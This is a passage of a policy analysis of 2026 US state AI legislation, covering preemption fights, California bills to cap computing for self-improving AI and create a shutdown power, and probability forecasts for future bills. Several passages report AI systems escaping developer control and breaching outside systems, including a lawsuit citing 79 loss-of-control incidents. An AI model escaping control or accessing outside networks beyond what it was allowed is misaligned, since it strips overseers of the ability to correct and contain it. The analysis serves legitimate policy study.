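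State AI laws follow no simple pattern by party. About 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. Three of the four states with no regular session are under full Republican control. Leaving out those three raises the Republican figure to about 70%, assuming none of them passed an AI law in a special session.

If the broadband threat had worked, states with more BEAD money should have passed fewer AI laws. States with a new AI law had $742 million on average and the rest had $921 million, but a few large states account for the difference. Counting California among the states with a new law changes the averages to about $780 million and $874 million. (Babwah Brennen's article gives these two figures the other way round, which does not fit the earlier ones.) Texas, which had no regular session, has the largest allocation,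 about $3.3 billion. Leaving it out as well lowers the average for states without a new law to about $745 million, below the $780 million for states with one.

This doesn't rule out a chilling effect. Total BEAD money is a rough measure of what a state could lose, and some pressure was more direct. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes the administration pressuring Republican allies in Florida and Utah. But the drop of 12 laws could also be ordinary variation, or legislatures may have had less left to do after passing so many AI laws in 2025.

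Babwah Brennen suspects that the order changed what new laws covered more than how many passed, because states were active on child safety and data centers, which the order had marked as less likely targets. Companion chatbot laws spread well beyond the two states that passed them in 2025. The number of data center laws hardly changed, at 27 and 28, though the newer ones were more restrictive. Babwah Brennen acknowledges that both subjects would probably have attracted attention without the order.

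A better test could use the exemptions to compare pass rates for bills on exposed subjects, such as frontier models, with those for bills on exempt subjects, in the same states before and after the order. Suppose the rate fell from 12% to 8% for exposed bills but rose from 10% to 11% for exempt ones. Relative to exempt bills, the rate for exposed bills would have fallen by five percentage points. If both rates had fallen by four points, the order would be an unlikely cause.

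Even that comparison could mislead, because legislators might have moved their effort from exposed subjects to exempt ones, which would widen the gap without reducing the total amount of regulation. Broad discrimination bills were already failing before the order, so researchers would have to check whether the decline sped up. They would also have to interview legislators, because pass rates don't include bills that sponsors decided not to introduce.

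### Discrimination laws or frontier laws?

The executive branch has put more pressure on discrimination laws than on frontier AI laws. The only state law the order names as an example is Colorado's 2024 law, which it says may force AI models "to produce false results". The Justice Department and the FTC then targeted the same law. The order also proposes a national disclosure standard and includes an instruction to look for state disclosure rules that violate the First Amendment. Both could affect frontier laws, but neither has led to a known challenge.

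By contrast, the FRONTIER Act in Congress would displace the main duties in all three frontier laws but leave states free to regulate companies that use AI on people. Colorado's replacement law and California's SB 947 would therefore mostly survive, though Colorado's duties on developers could lead to disputes.

Congress is thus more likely to override frontier laws by statute, but less would be lost, since it would replace them with similar or stricter duties. Nobody in the leading House negotiations is offering a federal replacement for impact assessments or bias audits. Federal hostility also added to opposition that had already stopped most discrimination bills, whereas the largest AI developers had come to accept the frontier laws. Their acceptance may be one reason no developer has sued. Another is that New York's and Illinois's laws have not yet taken effect, so challenges could still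 come.

The administration's position on frontier models has also shifted. Babwah Brennen notes that it has restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds, while still opposing state rules on them. A Justice Department lawyer could argue that these actions make frontier safety a federal matter, but would find it harder to argue that the risks are too speculative to regulate.

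### One national rule or many?

Supporters of preemption argue that AI crosses state lines and that 50 sets of rules would be hard to follow, especially for start-ups. White House adviser Michael Kratsios cited the burden on start-ups as a reason for the December order, according to ArcaMax. Obernolte wants Congress to define a "federal lane" first and leave the rest to the states.

The patchwork argument is strong for laws on automated decisions, whose definitions and duties vary widely. It is much weaker for the three frontier laws, which are nearly identical and put few duties on start-ups. Yet the FRONTIER Act would preempt the frontier laws and not the laws on automated decisions. A better argument for a federal frontier law is that the national government can do things states cannot easily do, such as use classified intelligence about weapons or order a dangerous model off the market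 nationwide.

The states' main reply is that Congress keeps proposing to stop them without passing protections of its own. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress on June 16, 2026, to remove preemption from the Obernolte–Trahan plan. They warned that a freeze would keep legislators from acting while AI was advancing quickly. Some conservatives in Congress also oppose preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter".

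Some opponents of preemption still want federal rules. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). LawAI opposed the June draft, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

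Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that any preemption will need votes from both parties. Trahan's floor may win over Democrats who want to protect state laws, but it would give up much of what Republicans and the industry want, because a state could still go further than Congress.

It could also be hard to apply. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, New York's 72-hour deadline would clearly stand and California's 15-day deadline would not. But if a state required a narrower audit than the federal one and made more of the results public, a court or agency would have to decide which law protected people better.

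## What does the record predict for the next frontier AI bills?

Bills that copy California's disclosure rules for frontier AI developers will probably pass in at least one more state in 2027. Bills that would let officials limit or halt AI development will probably fail, or lose those powers before they pass. Both forecasts fit the history of accountability bills. But that history may be a poor guide, because governors and legislators have become much more worried about advanced AI within a few months.

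The argument from the older bills has four steps:

1. Accountability bills with strict duties, organized opponents or a reluctant governor usually failed, shrank or took effect late.
2. Some new frontier bills have strict duties and will probably face similar opposition.
3. Strict duties and opposition affect frontier bills in much the same way.
4. Those frontier bills will therefore probably fail, shrink or take effect late.

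The evidence that strict duties hurt accountability bills is fairly good, since similar proposals did better after sponsors removed duties. But most AI bills fail anyway. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 99 laws from 634 bills in 2024 (16%) and 144 from 1,208 in 2025 (12%). A prediction that a particular bill will fail will therefore usually be right, even if the reasoning behind it is bad. The history is only useful if it helps identify the bills with better chances or predict which provisions legislators will remove.

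### What the new bills would do

On December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new two-year session, Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would cap the share of computing power that the leading developers could devote to such work and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would adjust both limits every quarter. Developers would publish monthly reports on their computing use, and independent evaluators would verify them. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Becker expects the bill to cover five companies, which he did not name.

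The office could also restrict the use of AI to automate AI research after certain findings that AI was advancing dangerously fast, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). One bill from Senator Jerry McNerney would go further and temporarily pause the development of self-improving AI, and another would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers also want safety standards and plans for shutting down unsafe AI in an emergency.

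Governor Newsom has drafted his own bill, which would let the state order an emergency shutdown when an AI system poses an imminent danger that its developer cannot or will not contain. Saxena (2026), in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that Newsom wants it passed before he leaves office in January. That would be hard because California's constitution bars legislators from acting on most regular-session bills for 30 days after introduction, unless three-quarters of a chamber agrees to waive the wait.

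Other states mostly have milder proposals. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* identifies frontier bills in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Massachusetts's S. 2630 reproduces California's text. Michigan's HB 4668 is closer to the original version of New York's RAISE Act and would add an outside auditor. Most legislatures begin a new two-year session in 2027, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, so sponsors in those states will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed.

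Bills in Maryland and Michigan would have made developers liable for harm from defective designs or missing warnings, much as manufacturers are for other products. Proposals to license developers are rarer. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) describes the closest recent example, a proposed ballot measure that would create a seven-member commission. Companies would have to submit a safety plan and notify the commission before expanding an AI system's capabilities. A license would be stricter because companies would need permission.

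Several of these proposals would therefore impose the strict duties that hurt accountability bills. Leonie Kessler of the Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors of Becker's bill, called it one of the strongest AI safety measures in the country. Becker has not yet settled what the independent evaluations would cost, and high cost estimates were among the main objections to AB 1018.

### Do the lessons carry over?

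Frontier bills go through the same legislatures as accountability bills and often face the same opponents. CalChamber opposed AB 13, AB 1018 and SB 1047, and TechNet criticized both Colorado's broad law and Illinois's frontier bill.

The best evidence comes from frontier bills themselves. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, with its liability and shutdown duties, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to weaken it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three frontier laws enacted so far as dealing mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These are only a few cases, but they fit the pattern among accountability bills.

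There are also good reasons to think frontier bills will do better than algorithmic accountability bills did. Becker's bill would directly regulate about five companies, so hospitals, landlords and grocers have little reason to oppose it. But SB 1047 failed even though it, too, would have regulated few companies.

Developers are also divided. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's audits, and Anthropic has warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. But both companies may still oppose a cap on their own research. The laws they supported mostly required what they already did, while a cap could stop work they consider essential to keeping up with competitors.

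The biggest difference from the accountability bills is how quickly officials have changed their views. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems got out of control, Newsom revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His order only asked experts to consider a shutdown mechanism and independent audits (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Two months later, he was promoting the mechanism himself in recommendations (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

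Attorney General Rob Bonta, another sponsor of Becker's bill, sued OpenAI in November. He said that experimental models had escaped the company's control and breached outside systems, and that OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents involving loss of control or access to outside networks. Legislators considering SB 1047 in 2024 had no comparable list of incidents.

Newsom's change of mind may not help for long. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reports that neither Democrat Xavier Becerra nor Republican Steve Hilton would commit to Newsom's safety guidelines during the campaign to succeed him. The next governor will decide on any bill that passes after early January. Governors vetoed or weakened the two strictest frontier bills that legislatures have passed.

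Congress could also block some of these bills. The June 2026 House draft applied to state laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, so it would clearly have covered a cap on research computing. The narrower FRONTIER Act is a greater threat to the mild disclosure bills that states are most likely to pass.

On balance, the older bills are a better guide to which provisions legislators will remove than to whether a frontier bill will pass. Sponsors in both fields gave up liability, bans and compulsory tests, but the two fields differ greatly in the number of opponents and the level of public concern.

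### A worked forecast

A forecaster can start with the passage rate for all AI bills, about 15%, and adjust it for a bill's features. Frontier bills are too few to have a reliable rate of their own. They made up only 2.9% of the 2025 bills that Gluck and colleagues classified, and of the six states that Botero and Zweifel-Keegan list for 2026, only Illinois has enacted a full frontier law. One in six is 17%, which is close enough to 15% to make that a reasonable starting rate.

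The adjustment is easiest to make with odds. A 15% chance means odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. A feature's likelihood ratio is the share of passed bills that have it divided by the share of failed bills that have it. A feature found in 40% of passed bills and 20% of failed bills has a ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds.

For Becker's bill, take a ratio of 0.25 for its power to limit development, 2 for the small number of regulated companies, and 3 for recent incidents and the attorney general's support:

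$$0.176 \times 0.25 \times 2 \times 3 = 0.265, \qquad \frac{0.265}{1 + 0.265} \approx 21\%$$

These ratios are illustrative, since no dataset provides them. The table shows the results for lower and higher values that are also plausible.

| Feature | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to limit development | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Few regulated companies | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Recent incidents and official support | 2 | 3 | 4 |
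| Chance of becoming law | 5% | 21% | 51% |

The starting rate matters just as much. New York passed 2.3% of its AI bills from 2019 to 2024. Applying the middle ratios to that rate gives a chance of passage of only about 3%.

The invented ratios are hard to replace with real ones because researchers usually describe only the bills that passed. For example, Babwah Brennen found that 32% of the AI laws enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties. The ratio would be 2 if 16% of failed bills had such sponsors, but 1 if 32% did, in which case cross-party sponsorship would not help predict whether a bill passes.

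Multiplying ratios can also count the same evidence twice when features overlap. Suppose that 60% of laws and 20% of failed bills have mild duties, and that developers support every mild bill and no others. Mild duties and developer support then each have a ratio of 3, and multiplying them gives 9, which raises a 15% chance to 61%. But a forecaster who already knows that a bill is mild learns nothing from the developers' support, so the correct ratio is 3, which gives a 35% chance. Real features overlap less completely. Bonta may support Becker's bill partly because of the incidents, so the table gives his support and the incidents a single ratio, but the estimate for the bill may still count some evidence twice.

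The 21% also includes cases where legislators remove the cap and pass the rest of the bill. If the cap had a 40% chance of surviving in a bill that passed, the chance of a law with a cap would be about 8%.

### How predictable are bills?

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict whether AI policies will be adopted or fail, using 1,233 bills, laws and other official measures, mostly American. It scores predictions by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a method's accuracy on adopted measures and its accuracy on failed ones. Guessing the same outcome every time scores 0.5.

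The right-hand column shows what those scores imply if 15% of bills pass, assuming each method is equally accurate for bills that pass and bills that fail.

| Information used | Balanced accuracy | Chance that a bill predicted to pass does so |
|---|---|---|
| The bill alone | 0.80 | 41% |
| Only the jurisdiction | 0.86 | 52% |
| The bill and earlier events | 0.89 | 59% |

If a method with a score of 0.80 predicted that a bill would pass, the bill would still probably fail. Of 100 bills, 15 would become law, and the method would correctly predict 12 of them. It would also wrongly predict that 17 of the 85 failed bills would pass.

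The benchmark is a useful check on the ratios for Becker's bill. A method that is right 80% of the time for both outcomes has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, when it predicts passage. The ratios in the high column multiply to 6, which would mean that three rough features are more informative than what a language model could learn from the bill. The 51% estimate is therefore probably too high.

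Predictions based only on where a measure came from worked better than predictions based on what it contained. This partly reflects the mix of measures in the collection. Congress enacted 14 of the 558 AI-related bills in the official records that Le and colleagues used, or 2.5%, and Khan and colleagues found that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. A method can therefore score well by predicting that bills in Congress will fail, but that doesn't help predict which of two California bills will pass. The improvement from including earlier events is more relevant here, because it suggests that timing and political pressure matter as well as a bill's text.

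The test is also weaker because a model may have seen a bill's outcome during training, which is hard to avoid. Le and colleagues found only three failed measures recent enough to rule this out. They have saved 68 predictions about pending measures to check after the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

Predicting which subjects will attract many bills seems easier than predicting which bills will pass. New York University's Center on Technology Policy correctly predicted that companion chatbots would be the most active area of state AI policy in 2026. Legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills and had enacted 14 by July, so even in the most active area, no more than about 14% of bills had become law.

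### Four proposals compared

The table applies the main predictors to four proposals, assuming that sponsors in other states reintroduce their bills and that someone in California introduces Newsom's draft. The percentages are judgments about the two-year sessions that end in 2028.

| Proposal | Helps it | Hurts it | Law in any form | Law with its strictest duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts copy of California's SB 53 | Mild duties that developers already follow elsewhere | The state passes few of its bills | 30% | 25% |
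| California emergency shutdown power | Recent incidents, no cost to companies in normal times | Newsom vetoed a shutdown duty in 2024, new governor uncommitted | 35% | 25% |
| California cap on computing for self-improvement | Few companies covered, attorney general's support | Limits developers' main work, unknown cost | 20% | 8% |
| Developer liability in Maryland or Michigan | Uses familiar product liability rules | Business groups usually fight new lawsuits, many developers covered | 5% | 3% |

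The shutdown power ranks above the cap, although it sounds more drastic. An emergency power places no burden on companies until officials use it, while a cap would restrict their research every day. Legislators could also weaken the power without removing it, for example by requiring a judge's approval.

McNerney's pause has worse prospects than the cap, because it would stop the work altogether. But legislatures sometimes vote for pauses. Colorado paused purchases of facial recognition software in 2022, and in 2026 legislators in Maine and New York passed temporary bans on new data centers, though Maine's governor vetoed that state's bill.

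Senator Jerry McNerney's earlier bill, SB 813, suggests how a proposal like this might develop. According to McNerney, the original version would have let companies volunteer for certification by expert panels in return for some legal protection. His office's *Legislature Approves McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the final bill as a framework for independent assessments. It became law in the second year of the session, so even a voluntary system took most of two years.

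Such delays matter more if AI improves quickly. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws have asked developers to make an independently verified safety agreement now, rather than keep racing "while governments work to catch up".

### Predictions to check

The predictions below cover passage, dilution, delay and repeal. If eight states each had an independent 15% chance of passing a disclosure law, there would be a 73% chance that at least one succeeded. The forecast is 65% because the states' chances are not independent and Congress might act first.

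Illinois is unlikely to delay its audits, because two of the companies facing them supported them and few legislators voted against the bill. But the audits don't start until 2028, so opponents have a full session to postpone them, as they did with Colorado's law.

Readers can score each forecast by squaring the difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 65% forecast scores 0.12 if the event happens and 0.42 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

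| Type | Prediction | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Another state makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | December 31, 2027 | 65% |
| Passage | California enacts an emergency shutdown power while Newsom is governor | January 4, 2027 | 4% |
| Passage | Any state caps computing for self-improving AI or pauses its development | December 31, 2027 | 6% |
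| Passage | Any state creates special liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models | December 31, 2027 | 5% |
| Dilution | If Becker's bill becomes law, it has no binding cap on computing for self-improvement | September 30, 2028 | 60% |
| Delay | Becker's bill does not become law in its first year | October 31, 2027 | 90% |
| Delay | Illinois postpones the January 2028 start of its audits | December 31, 2027 | 12% |
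| Repeal | California, New York or Illinois repeals its duty to publish safety frameworks | December 31, 2027 | 2% |
| Repeal | Congress overrides the main duties in the three state laws | December 31, 2027 | 10% |
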